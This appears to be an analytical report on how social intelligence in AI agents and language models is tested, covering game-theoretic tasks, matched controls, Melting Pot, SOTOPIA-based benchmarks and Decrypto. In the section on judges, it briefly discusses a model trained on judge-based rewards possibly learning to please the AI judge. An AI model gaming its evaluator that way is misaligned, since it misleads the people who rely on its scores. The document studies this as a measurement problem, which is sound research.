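Varying how many steps players must reason about each other's reasoning looks like the most purely social way to adjust a test's demands, but matching pennies shows why this is hard to do. In this game, two players each show heads or tails, and one tries to match while the other tries to avoid a match. Suppose the avoiding player always shows heads. A matching player who expects this also shows heads. An avoiding player who expects that response switches to tails, and a matching player who expects the switch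 also shows tails. With one more step each, both return to heads. The matching player therefore makes the same move after one step of reasoning as after five, so a single round can't show how many steps the player used.

Deeper reasoning also takes more working memory and computing time. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention an extreme case, the *elusive-model paradox*. A predator tries to guess where its prey will be, and the prey tries to guess where the predator will look. If one is better at inference, it will anticipate the other. If both can model any behaviour that a computer could produce, they will be unable to reach some decisions in finite time.

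### An opponent with a longer memory

The number of past moves an opponent takes into account seems easy to adjust. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies bases each move on the evaluated agent's last k moves. Each of those was heads or tails, so there are 2^k possible *contexts*. If the opponent's reply in one context gives no information about its reply in another, the agent has to encounter every context at least once to learn all the replies.

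| k | Contexts | Largest share an agent can meet in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 100% |
| 6 | 64 | 100% |
| 10 | 1,024 | Under 10% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | Under 0.01% |

If the opponent also takes its own last k moves into account, the number rises to 4^k. In both cases, increasing k adds more to explore and remember but does not make the opponent any more social.

An agent may not need to learn all the contexts, because its own moves determine which ones come up. If it always shows heads, it soon settles into a single context, and if the opponent's reply there is heads, the agent wins every round from then on. If the opponent's reply to each context is picked at random and then fixed, there is a 75% chance that at least one of always showing heads and always showing tails will win in this way, however large k is.

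An agent can also save effort by understanding the opponent. Suppose the opponent, which wants the coins to differ, shows whichever side the agent has used less often in its last 19 moves. There are 524,288 possible sequences of those moves, and an agent that stores them one by one would need a very long time to learn. An agent that realises the opponent is trying to avoid the agent's most-used side can predict every move. The memory needed for a given k can therefore depend on whether the agent understands what the opponent is trying to do.

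### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each task according to how the agent did on the previous ones. Item response theory, which many tests for humans use, explains why this saves time. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends on the difference between ability and difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

An agent with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance of passing a task of difficulty 2 and a 95% chance of passing one of difficulty −1. The tester learns little from the easier task because the result is almost certain in advance. In this model, the information from one task is P × (1 − P), where P is the agent's chance of passing. This is 0.25 for the well-matched task and about 0.045 for the easy one, so one well-matched task gives more information than five easy ones.

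The test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in 2010 adjusts the complexity of its environments to the agent's level. The tester can stop it at any time, and the score becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The 2014 framework for social tests covers only non-adaptive tests, in which each episode is independent of earlier results.

A social version could move an agent from the alternator to a learning opponent and then to stronger learners. The tester would need to rank opponents by difficulty, and complexity is a poor guide to that. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated the complexity of each environment on the crowded Lambda boards by compressing its description. More complex environments still tended to give lower scores, but the relationship was weaker than for a single agent. The random agent had also made the boards much harder for the learners, although it follows a very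 simple rule. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of the environment and the difficulty of the other agents add up, but they have no formula for the sum.

The order of difficulty can also differ from one agent to the next. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that always plays paper is impossible to beat for an agent that always plays rock, but the easiest possible opponent for an agent that always plays scissors.

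Without a common scale, scores from different populations are hard to compare. Tešić and colleagues point out that a system scoring 30% in one area and 80% in another isn't necessarily better at the second, since the tasks there may be easier. An adaptive social test would make this problem worse, because it gives more able agents harder opponents. If one agent won half its games against alternators and another won half against expert negotiators, the tester would need to know how much harder the negotiators were before comparing the two agents.

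## How can the effect of other abilities be removed or estimated?

Changing the opponents in a test also changes how much the evaluated agent has to remember, search for and learn. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo considered correcting scores for spatial intelligence. In theory, a tester should calculate how much of the score comes from it and subtract that amount, but they thought this would be very difficult.

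Testers have five main options. They can make the non-social part of the game trivial, or make sure every agent has mastered it. They can average over many different worlds. They can compare the social task with a *matched control*, which is the same task except that it doesn't require dealing with another agent. Or they can estimate several abilities at once with a statistical model.

### Trivial worlds

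Matching pennies requires almost no non-social ability except spotting patterns. In a 2011 tournament between computer programs, only those that found patterns in their opponents' play did better than random. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that some programs may beat humans at this game even though they can do nothing else.

A slightly larger world allows teamwork. In the two researchers' version of the predator-prey game, three predators have six moves to catch one prey on a 4×4 grid. The game requires little spatial ability, but it also leaves little room for skilled play. Predators that coordinate adequately always win, so the game can't distinguish between agents above that level.

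Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo evaluated five games and found none valid as a test of social intelligence. Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma cover too little of social intelligence, RoboCup requires too many other abilities, and predator-prey and Pac-Man work only for agents of low ability.

### Training and screening

A tester can keep a richer world if every agent masters it before the test, which is why Melting Pot allows unlimited practice. Agents need less training if many tests share one world. *Social cognition paradigms ex machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) proposes putting many tasks from research on humans and animals into a single kind of gridworld, where an agent would have to learn to see and move only once.

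Screening means excluding agents that fail a solo version of the game. The pass mark has to be very high. Suppose a game takes 20 correct moves in a row. An agent that gets each move right 95% of the time will finish 36% of its games, and one that does so 99% of the time will finish 82%. Both would pass a screening test that required 95% accuracy, but their scores would differ by 46 percentage points even if their social ability were equal.

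Solo practice may also not be enough, because an agent that moves easily around an empty kitchen may start bumping into things when it also has to watch a partner. If it practises with partners instead, it learns social habits along with the physical skills. A tester who excludes agents that lack the necessary skills learns nothing about their social ability. Every algorithm in Melting Pot's original cooking games would have been excluded, since none of them learned to cook.

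To compare humans with robots, some researchers have proposed the reverse approach of handicapping the humans. People would meet in a virtual environment that limits their perception and communication to what a robot has. Better eyesight would then no longer give them an advantage, although they might do worse because they were not used to such a body.

### Communication without language

A tester may also want to remove the need for language, but a test without any communication would leave out much of social life. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest adding signalling actions, which allow communication without language because the signals have no meaning until the agents give them one. The tester can also make the signals visible to only some agents, so that teammates can communicate without their opponents noticing.

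Suppose a sender sees which of two boxes contains a reward, and a receiver has to choose a box. The sender can show a red or a blue light, so the task involves no vocabulary or grammar. In the first round the receiver can only guess, with a 50% chance of success. If the tester then reveals where the reward was, the receiver knows what the sender meant by that colour and can work out what the other colour means.

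Memory matters more when there are more signals. If there are ten boxes and ten colours, the receiver has to see nine of the colours in use before it can work out the last. This takes about 19 rounds on average if the reward is equally likely to be in any box. A tester who wants to avoid measuring memory should therefore use few signals.

Even with only two signals, a sender and receiver can face a problem that a good memory doesn't solve. Suppose the sender uses red for the left box, but the receiver takes red to mean the right box. They fail, and both try to correct the mistake. The sender switches to blue for left, while the receiver decides that red means left and blue means right. They fail again, and if both keep switching, they will never succeed. One of them has to keep its code while the other adapts, so each needs some idea of what the other will do.

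A signalling task works as a social test only if the partner can adapt. If the sender's code is fixed, the receiver only has to learn what each signal means, as with traffic lights. Agents that trained together are also unsuitable partners, because they may already share a code.

### Averaging over different spaces

As an alternative to subtracting spatial intelligence, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo propose using such a wide variety of environments that other abilities don't bias the average. They also want different kinds of spaces so that agents can't specialise in one.

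Averaging an agent's score over many worlds reduces the effect of skills that help in some worlds and hurt in others, but not the effect of skills that help in every world. Suppose skills of the first kind change an agent's score with a standard deviation of 0.2. If these effects are independent across worlds, the standard deviation of the agent's average over n worlds is 0.2/√n, which is 0.1 for four worlds and 0.02 for a hundred. If the agent's skill at navigation also adds 0.1 to its score in every world, its average will still be 0.1 too high after a hundred worlds.

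A large number of scenarios can make a test look more varied than it is. The Melting Pot contest tested entries on 51 scenarios, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* describes only four game environments. The other players varied a great deal, but the scenarios shared these four environments, so an entry with a good routine for getting around one of them could benefit from it in many scenarios.

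Spatial and social ability may also overlap. The Transmitter's *Social space* describes an experiment at Johns Hopkins University in which 48 young adults had to imagine how a scene looked from another position. People with better social skills, as measured by a questionnaire about autistic traits, did better than others when a human-like figure was in that position, but not when an object was there. Using the figure version to measure spatial ability and subtracting the result from a social score would therefore also remove some social ability. The object version is a better measure of the spatial ability to subtract, and comparing the two versions is an example of a matched control.

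### False beliefs and false photographs

The best-known matched control comes from research on children. In a *false-belief task*, a puppet called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. A second puppet, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. A child who points to the box fails, and many researchers have concluded that such a child doesn't understand that Sally can be wrong.

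But the child also has to remember where the marble was and avoid blurting out where it is now. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* describes a long debate over whether the task depends on a dedicated system for thinking about minds or on general abilities like working memory and self-control. Rebecca Saxe, writing in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, explains that the way to find out is to use an equally difficult task that doesn't involve anyone's thoughts.

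Debbie Zaitchik published such a task in 1990. According to her abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an actor photographs an object, which then moves somewhere else. Before seeing the picture, the child has to say where the object will be in it. In one version, one person lay on a mat for the photograph and another then took their place, and most three-year-olds said the photograph would show the second person. Young children found the photograph task about as hard as the false-belief task, though it should have been easy if their difficulty were specific to minds. This suggests that they may have trouble with any conflict between an earlier situation and the present one.

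Autistic children, by contrast, reliably passed the photograph task but struggled with false beliefs, as did deaf children whose hearing parents did not sign. Simon Baron-Cohen and Alan Leslie, who had proposed that autism involves a specific difficulty with understanding minds, used the task to test their theory. According to a Macmillan textbook, Leslie and Thaiss reported in 1992 that autistic participants were much better at false pictures than at false beliefs, while typical four-year-olds were better at false beliefs.

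This reversal is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the belief task is harder for everyone. *Understanding drawings and beliefs* reported a similar result using drawings as a control. Autistic participants did as well with drawings as typical four-year-olds and people with intellectual disabilities, but significantly worse with beliefs.

These results depend on how well the control matches the social task, because two tasks can be equally hard for different reasons. Later researchers gave three- and four-year-olds closely matched versions of the belief and photograph tasks. The two were equally difficult on average, but children's performance on them was not substantially correlated. Drawing children's attention to the back of the photograph helped them, while drawing it to the person with the false belief did not. The researchers concluded that children were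 confused about which scene the photograph question referred to.

The photograph also isn't really false. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives an example in which Julia thinks an ice cream van is at the lake when it is at the town hall. She is wrong about where the van is now, but a photograph of it at the lake would correctly show where it was earlier. A child could pass the photograph task by understanding that pictures show the past, without understanding that anything can misrepresent the present.

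The autistic and deaf children were also at least two years older than the typical children, according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, which suggests that language may have contributed to their results. *Empirical Failures of the Claim* reports that children with specific language impairment, Down syndrome, Williams syndrome and several other conditions also fail false-belief tasks. Failing the task is therefore weak evidence that autistic children have a specific difficulty with beliefs, though they may still have one. A question like "Where will Sally look for her marble?" takes some language to understand, so a fair control would need a question of similar complexity.

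### Replacing a live partner with a recording

In the false-belief task the child only watches, so the experimenter can remove Sally's beliefs from the story and leave the rest mostly unchanged. This is harder in a game where a partner reacts to the agent being evaluated. One approach is to record the partner's moves in a live session and replay them in the control condition. The agent then sees the same kind of behaviour, but its own moves can't influence the partner.

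This works only if the agent behaves as it did in the recorded session. Suppose the agent wins a round of matching pennies when both coins show the same side, and its opponent shows the opposite of what the agent showed in the previous round. An agent that understands this can win every round after the first by switching between heads and tails each round. In the recorded session, the agent opened with tails, so the opponent showed heads in the second round, then tails, then heads again. The table shows the agent's average reward in a long game if it keeps switching.

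| The agent's opening move | Live opponent | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, as in the recording | 1 | 1 |
| Heads | 1 | −1 |

The agent has the same understanding of its opponent in both rows. If it opens with tails, the live game and the control are the same. If it opens with heads, it is out of step with the recording and loses every later round, unless it notices and changes its strategy.

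In a game with objects, a recorded cook may reach for an onion that the agent has put somewhere else this time, then carry nothing to the pot and block the way. This makes the control harder than the live game for non-social reasons. The recording also usually stops matching the game quickly. If an agent repeats its earlier choice 90% of the time, the chance that its first 20 choices all match the recorded session is only 12%.

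A tester could make many recordings and keep switching to the one that best fits what the agent has done so far. But the better the fit, the more the control would respond to the agent as another player does, which would give the agent a reason to predict its responses.

### The subtraction problem

Even with a perfect control, it isn't obvious how to combine the two scores. If agent A scores 0.9 on the control and 0.6 on the social task, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.3, it is unclear which agent has more social ability.

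| Comparison | A | B | Which looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost on the social task | 0.3 | 0.2 | B |
| Share of the control score kept | 67% | 60% | A |
| Drop in log-odds | 1.79 | 0.85 | B |

Each row assumes a different way that the abilities combine. Subtraction makes sense if the social demand costs an agent a fixed number of points, however good its other abilities are. The ratio makes sense if the agent has to succeed at two independent parts, so that its chance of success is its chance on the physical part multiplied by its chance on the social part. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are the natural scale for item response theory, in which the social demand adds a fixed amount of difficulty.

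A tester can't tell from the scores alone which assumption is right. That would take more data, for example from versions of the game that make the physical part harder but keep the social part the same. If the ratio stayed constant as the control score fell, that would support the assumption of two hurdles.

Some results don't depend on the scale. If two agents have the same control score, the one with the higher social score does better on all three measures. The comparison with drawings is an example, because the groups did equally well on the control. Equal control scores are less informative if everyone gets full marks, since one group may still have found the control much easier. The reversal that Leslie and Thaiss found also holds under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order, because each group did better on a different task.

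Difference scores are also noisy. Suppose the control and the social task each have a reliability of 0.8, equal variances and a correlation of 0.6. If each variance is 1, then:

variance of the difference = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and their scores are standardized to a variance of 1, each score has an error variance of 0.2. The errors are independent, so the difference between the scores has an error variance of 0.4. If the tests correlate at 0.6, the total variance of the difference is 0.8. Half of that is error, so the difference has a reliability of only 0.5.

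A closer match between the tests makes the difference less reliable. If their correlation were 0.7, the reliability of the difference would drop to 0.33, because more of what the tests measure would cancel out while the errors would remain. To raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, the tester would have to make both tests four times as long. Testers may therefore learn very little about an individual agent from a difference that is clear between two large groups.

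### Measurement layouts

A statistical model can use many tasks instead of one pair. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) introduced *measurement layouts*, which estimate several abilities from the pattern of an agent's successes and failures. If an agent fails to find a hidden object, it may have trouble steering, or it may not understand that objects still exist when out of sight. If it can reach visible objects in equally awkward places, steering is probably not the problem.

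Tešić and colleagues applied this method to entries in the Melting Pot contest. The contest's organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios with the social demands it made on the agents. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these demands and assumed that each required a separate ability. They also gave every entry a *base chance*, meant to represent how well it does when a scenario makes none of these demands.

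For each scenario, the model multiplies seven numbers. It uses the entry's ability for a demand that is present and the base chance for one that is absent. The product is the expected score, from 0 to 1. Because the numbers are multiplied, a strength in one ability can't fully make up for a weakness in another. The researchers fitted the model separately to each entry, using a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for every ability.

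The model predicted scores poorly for some entries in their full list of estimates. The table shows two entries from that list, with 94% ranges in brackets.

| | An entry from Team 1 | An entry from Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 (0.83–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| Being a visitor | 0.97 (0.93–1.00) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.82 (0.74–0.91) |
| Following conventions | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) | 0.70 (0.62–0.78) |
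| Forgiveness | 0.80 (0.65–0.97) | 0.68 (0.54–0.83) |
| Teaching | 0.77 (0.61–0.93) | 0.68 (0.53–0.83) |
| Time pressure | 0.39 (0.31–0.48) | 0.63 (0.49–0.77) |
| Being prosocial to newcomers | 0.42 (0.30–0.55) | 0.58 (0.41–0.76) |

The profiles show differences that an average score would hide. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model's expected scores are 0.29 for the Team 1 entry and 0.23 for the Team 4 entry. In a scenario that requires only reciprocity, the Team 4 entry has the higher expected score, 0.23 compared with 0.14.

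Among the entries that the model predicted well enough, those with higher scores had higher base chances, so Tešić and colleagues think the top entries did best where cooperation wasn't needed. Some lower-scoring entries were significantly better at reciprocity and following conventions. The entries did not differ significantly in teaching, forgiveness or handling time pressure, possibly because few scenarios involved some of these.

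The base chance is hard to interpret. The researchers describe it as the probability of success when no demands are present, but the formula multiplies it by itself once for each absent demand, which reduces the Team 1 entry's 0.84 to 0.29. Small differences in the base chance can therefore change the expected score a lot. Base chances of 0.85 and 0.74, both of which occur in the contest, give expected scores of about 0.32 and 0.12.

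The number of demands in the model also changes the estimated abilities. Suppose we fit the model exactly to agents A and B from the subtraction problem. With a single demand, their abilities equal their social scores, 0.6 and 0.3, and the control makes no difference. If we add six demands that neither task makes, the abilities become 0.66 and 0.54, so B looks much closer to A even though the agents' scores haven't changed.

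The ratio of ability to base chance is the same in both versions, 0.67 for A and 0.60 for B. The assumption that hurdles are independent thus settles the subtraction problem in this model. Comparing entries by this ratio would be safer than comparing them by the abilities alone. The Team 1 entry's ratio for being a visitor is above 1, so the model predicts that the entry will do better when this "demand" is present.

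### How well the model predicts

Tešić and colleagues tested the model on data they had not used to fit it. They averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave most entries 816 averages (16 for each of the 51 scenarios). They fitted the model to 653 of these and used it to predict the other 163.

They compared the measurement layout with three standard prediction methods, which used the same demands but did not estimate abilities. For most entries, all of them did better than guessing the entry's average score. The two more flexible methods, XGBoost and TabPFN, were slightly more accurate than the measurement layout, which did about as well as linear regression. For several entries, every method predicted poorly.

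The researchers reported ability profiles only for entries where the model's R², the share of the variation in scores that it explains, was above 0.25. Even for these entries, up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. Other abilities, the physical worlds and chance could all contribute to this unexplained variation.

The test was also easier than predicting results in new situations. Since 653 isn't a multiple of 16, the researchers must have split the data by block rather than by whole scenario. Most scenarios probably had blocks in both sets, so the model was mainly predicting new episodes of scenarios it already had data on. A stricter test would leave out whole scenarios, or all the scenarios from one of the physical worlds.

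### What the abilities owe to the annotations

The abilities are named after the organisers' labels, and the data can't confirm that those names are right. There were originally 16 demands, each either present or absent in a scenario. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism were present in exactly the same scenarios, so Tešić and colleagues kept time pressure and dropped the other two. They kept teaching and dropped sanctioning for the same reason. The scores would be the same if the ability they call "time pressure" were really skill at choosing partners. "Visitor" only records that the agents under test were in the minority, so it doesn't name an ability.

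The researchers then kept only demands that were associated with lower scores, because a demand should make a task harder. This removed six more. But a scenario that makes a social demand can still be easy for other reasons. If every scenario that required trust took place in a world with plenty of food, scores there would be high and this rule would remove trust from the model. Conversely, a demand that has no effect on scores would stay in the model if it occurred mostly in a difficult world.

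The most serious problem for isolating social ability is that the model leaves out the physical worlds. If most scenarios labelled "convention following" involved planting berries, an entry that was bad at planting would get a low score for following conventions, even if it understood the conventions perfectly. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the worlds may bias the results. They did not have enough data to include them in this model, but suggest doing so in future ones.

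More data would help only if the scenarios tested the same social demand in several physical worlds, and several social demands in each world. A tester could then use the model to check whether an entry that struggles with conventions does so wherever it has to follow them, or only where it also has to plant berries.

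## Do current tests of language models isolate social ability?

Tests of language models avoid many of the problems that physical worlds caused in Melting Pot, because the environment is all text and the models don't have to move around a kitchen or plant berries. But every task requires reading and writing, and long conversations also test memory. A conversation also has no built-in score, so someone has to judge how well it went.

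### Role-played conversations

Many current tests build on SOTOPIA, an environment that Xuhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023. In SOTOPIA, two language models each play a character with a profile and a private goal, such as persuading the other character to donate to a charity (Goel and Zhu, *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, 2025). On each turn, a character can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action or leave.

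Another language model, originally GPT-4, then reads the conversation and rates each character on seven dimensions. The main one is *goal completion*, scored from 0 to 10. The others cover believability, the characters' relationship, knowledge gained, secrets kept, social rules and money. Goal completion is closest to the 2014 definition of social intelligence, which is based on results and not on warmth. Averaging all seven scores also rewards tact and good manners.

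Goel and Zhu tested how well models handle a long acquaintance by having them play the same two characters in 40 consecutive conversations. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024, and had people play the same roles for comparison. At first, each model received the full text of all its earlier conversations. Goal completion and believability fell over the series for every model, while people did well throughout.

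The researchers then replaced each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words, and the models' scores improved significantly. At least part of the decline therefore came from how the models handled a long record. By the 40th conversation, even the summaries total 7,800 to 11,700 words.

The summaries saved space, but they also listed useful negotiation techniques and what each character had learned about the other's likes, dislikes and habits. Picking out what matters about a partner is a social skill, so some of the gain may have come from having this done in advance. Comparing these summaries with plain ones of the same length would show how much.

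In a harder set of scenarios, success depended on using what had happened in earlier conversations. The models with summaries stayed believable but scored significantly lower than people on goal completion. This could be a social failure or a failure to find the right detail in the record.

### Communication barriers

Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Veil*, made SOTOPIA conversations harder by changing how one of the two characters talks. They used three barriers:

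- **Semantic vagueness:** the character replaces names and details with words like "it" and "that thing".
- **Sociocultural mismatch:** the character has a different style of communication, and might say "we'll think about it" to mean no.
- **Emotional interference:** the character is too upset to explain what it wants.

GPT-4o-mini played the difficult character, and one of four small models played the partner. The researchers ran 180 conversations for each barrier and 180 with no barrier, all limited to 20 turns. GPT-4o judged the results. The table shows the partner's goal completion.

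| Partner | No barrier | Vagueness | Cultural mismatch | Emotional interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.60 | 5.61 | 5.35 | 5.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.48 | 5.99 | 5.71 | 5.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.73 | 6.81 | 6.45 | 6.48 |
| Mistral-8B | 6.83 | 3.91 | 5.31 | 4.48 |

The judge also rated mutual understanding on a scale of 1 to 5, and this rating fell further. With GPT-4o-mini as the partner, it dropped from 4.56 to 1.76 with vagueness, to 2.41 with a cultural mismatch and to 2.03 with emotional interference.

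GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B scored about the same without a barrier, but Qwen3-4B scored 1.2 points higher when the other character was vague. General skill at these conversations is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Qwen3-4B may be better at dealing with a vague person, or just at interpreting vague sentences.

Vagueness mainly makes the language harder to understand. A model has to work out what "it" refers to, which it would also have to do when reading an unsigned note. A cultural mismatch requires knowing how people in different cultures refuse a request, which a model could have learned as a fact from its training text. Emotional interference is the most social of the three, because the partner may have to calm the other character down before getting an answer, but the upset character also leaves out information.

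Some of the drop may be unavoidable. The difficult character had instructions to block understanding, for example by not confirming what its partner had understood. Xuan and colleagues told the partners to ask questions and paraphrase, but this made little difference. The models may be bad at repairing misunderstandings, or this character may not have cleared them up for any partner. Having people play the partner would help distinguish these explanations.

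### The judge and the partner

Goel and Zhu noticed that GPT-4 rated believability too high, mostly late in the series, when the text was long. They gave GPT-4 a checklist of eight failures, such as repeating a sentence or stalling, and took 5 points off the 10-point score for each, so one wrong mark could halve a perfect score. On the item about characters repeating their exact private goals, a manual check contradicted 17 of GPT-4's 50 positive marks.

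AI judges also have trouble comparing two replies. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human experts on 152 pairs of role-played replies. For each pair, judges could decide that the first reply was better, the second was better, both were good or both were poor. A trained human annotator matched the experts' verdict 84% of the time, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max matched it only 43% to 45% of the time.

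Xuan and colleagues found much better agreement, with a correlation of about 0.80 between human and automatic ratings. The two results are compatible, because a judge may easily tell a conversation that broke down from one that went smoothly, yet be poor at choosing between two decent replies. So AI judges are more trustworthy for detecting large differences than for ranking models of similar ability.

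A character's goal score also depends on who plays the other character. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models both with a copy of themselves and with GPT-4o. The table shows goal completion in the 14 hardest SOTOPIA scenarios, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last four are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | With a copy of itself | With GPT-4o |
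|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 6.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.33 | 6.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.34 | 6.69 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.69 | 6.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.67 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.86 | 6.20 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 5.14 | 6.33 |

Feng and colleagues conclude from the reasoning models' low scores that social intelligence requires different skills from analytical reasoning. But o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 once GPT-4o played the other character, so much of their deficit came from being paired with copies of themselves. GPT-4o still scored higher than the others, but it was also both the partner and the judge. It may have performed better, or the judge may have given higher scores to writing like its own.

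Training can also teach a model what judges like. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards based on SOTOPIA's own rating system. Across all 90 scenarios, with GPT-4o as the partner, the model's goal score rose from 6.71 to 8.42, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts also found its replies more strategic, so the gain probably doesn't come only from pleasing the judge, but we don't know how much of it does.

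SOTOPIA scores from different studies are hard to compare when the partner and judge models differ. In Feng and colleagues' results, a model trained with a method called Sotopia-RL scored 8.31 with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-4B as the partner and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, and its Sotopia-RL model scored 4.79. Because both the partner and the judge changed, we can't tell which caused the drop. Having both judges rate the same transcripts would show how much of it came from the judge.

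### Scripted stories and human votes

A test can avoid needing a judge by offering a fixed set of replies. *SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from Thorndike's definition and measures whether a model reaches social goals and whether it recognises the skills needed to do so. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories, each about a protagonist with a goal, such as escaping a bully. At each turning point the model chooses what the protagonist says, and the choice determines what happens next. An average story has about nine plot lines, and only one or two end in success.

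For the second measure, the model answers 2,493 multiple-choice questions about 32 interpersonal skills. For example, it might have to pick the remark that shows persuasive skill. This partly tests vocabulary, because the model has to know what each skill's name means.

Chen and colleagues tested 19 models from 2025 or earlier. The best model trailed the average human by 23.8 percentage points in Chinese and 17.2 in English at reaching goals, but by only 3.2 and 4.6 points at recognising skills. The human averages are imprecise because they come from 20 graduate students who each played 14 stories. In competitive stories, for instance, people succeeded 55% of the time in Chinese and 40% in English, and this difference may be due to chance or to the language.

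The models also tended to choose kind and positive behaviour, even when it made them miss the goal. A model may be able to manipulate a rival but not do so. Its score then reflects the values it learned in training as well as its social ability. Telling the model to pick the most effective reply, even if it conflicts with those values, might reduce this effect.

Fixed stories also don't test adaptation, because the other characters follow a script. A model succeeds if its answer matches what the screenwriter thought would happen. Among models with public weights, larger ones did better on both measures, which suggests that general capability helps but doesn't show how much.

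Wang and colleagues let models reply freely and paid people to judge the replies. They define social intelligence as staying in character, inferring what people think and feel, and choosing suitable behaviour. Each model writes out its character's thoughts under headings such as emotions, beliefs and intentions, then continues the scene with one reply. At least three people then compare the replies of two models. The researchers used 17,676 votes to rank 15 models with Elo ratings, and GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 came top.

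This removes the bias of AI judges but not the other confounds. A model still needs acting skill to stay in character, and it has to follow a detailed format before anyone reads its reply. Because it replies only once per scene, it cannot learn about its partner. The ranking of models also changed with the type of scene, so a model that handled friendships well did not necessarily handle conflicts well.

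Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities", or nearly unrelated to them. They cite two pairs of models that performed comparably on coding and science tests but differed on their social intelligence test. Two pairs chosen from 15 models can't establish this, and the smallest models scored lowest on the social test, which suggests that the two abilities are related. The correlation between social and problem-solving scores across all 15 models would be more informative.

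### A word game with few other demands

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, tried to remove the confounds by choosing a simple game. Decrypto is a board game about secret messages that needs no arithmetic, map or long text. Two teammates, Alice and Bob, play against an eavesdropper, Eve. It works like this:

1. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane.
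2. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits from 1 to 4. For 2-3-4, she has to hint at jazz, thunder and plane, and might say "bass, Zeus, takeoff".
3. Bob and Eve each guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but everyone can see all the earlier hints and codes.
4. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice. They win if they survive eight turns.

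Good hints have to be clear to Bob but not to Eve, so Alice must think about what each of them knows. Bob can also use this. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, the weight he should give each possible code is:

weight = how well the code fits the hints × (1 − chance that Eve would guess it)

Suppose two codes fit the hints equally well, but Eve would guess the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The weights are then in the ratio 0.2 to 0.8, so Bob should be 80% confident in the second code. If the first had been right, Alice would probably have chosen hints that were harder for Eve.

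A player can also do well without such reasoning. The researchers wrote two programs based on *word embeddings*, GloVe and Word2Vec, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. The program playing Alice picks hints close to each keyword, and the one playing Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword. If both use the same embedding, Bob never makes a mistake. Teams that share an embedding beat every language model tested, but only because they share a code, much like the blind agents in the Prediction Game.

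Human partners prevent this. The researchers recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1-70B, then replayed them with other players as Bob or Eve. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Player | Wrong guesses as Bob in ten games | Games won as Bob | Codes intercepted as Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 11 | 40% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended thinking) | 12.7 | 17% | 14 |
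| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 18.7 | 3% | 8.3 |
| GloVe | 20 | 0% | 9 |
| Word2Vec | 20 | 0% | 8 |

The embedding programs lost every game when they played as Bob, because people don't choose hints by the programs' rules. But GloVe intercepted nearly as many codes as GPT-4o when it played as Eve. GloVe only compares new hints with the average of the old ones, so intercepting codes at that level requires word association but no insight into Alice.

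The comparison between humans and models is also slightly unfair, because each Alice chose her hints while watching her original partner's guesses, and her recorded hints can't adapt to a new Bob. Ten games is a small sample. The result does not depend much on how the researchers explained the rules, at least for the two Llama models they checked. Across 625 combinations of instructions, model size mattered much more than wording.

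Playing without Eve would be a simple way to isolate the social part. Bob would still have to understand the hints, but he would not have to consider an eavesdropper. If two players did equally well in that version but one did better in the full game, word association would be unlikely to explain the gap.

### What the models knew about the other players

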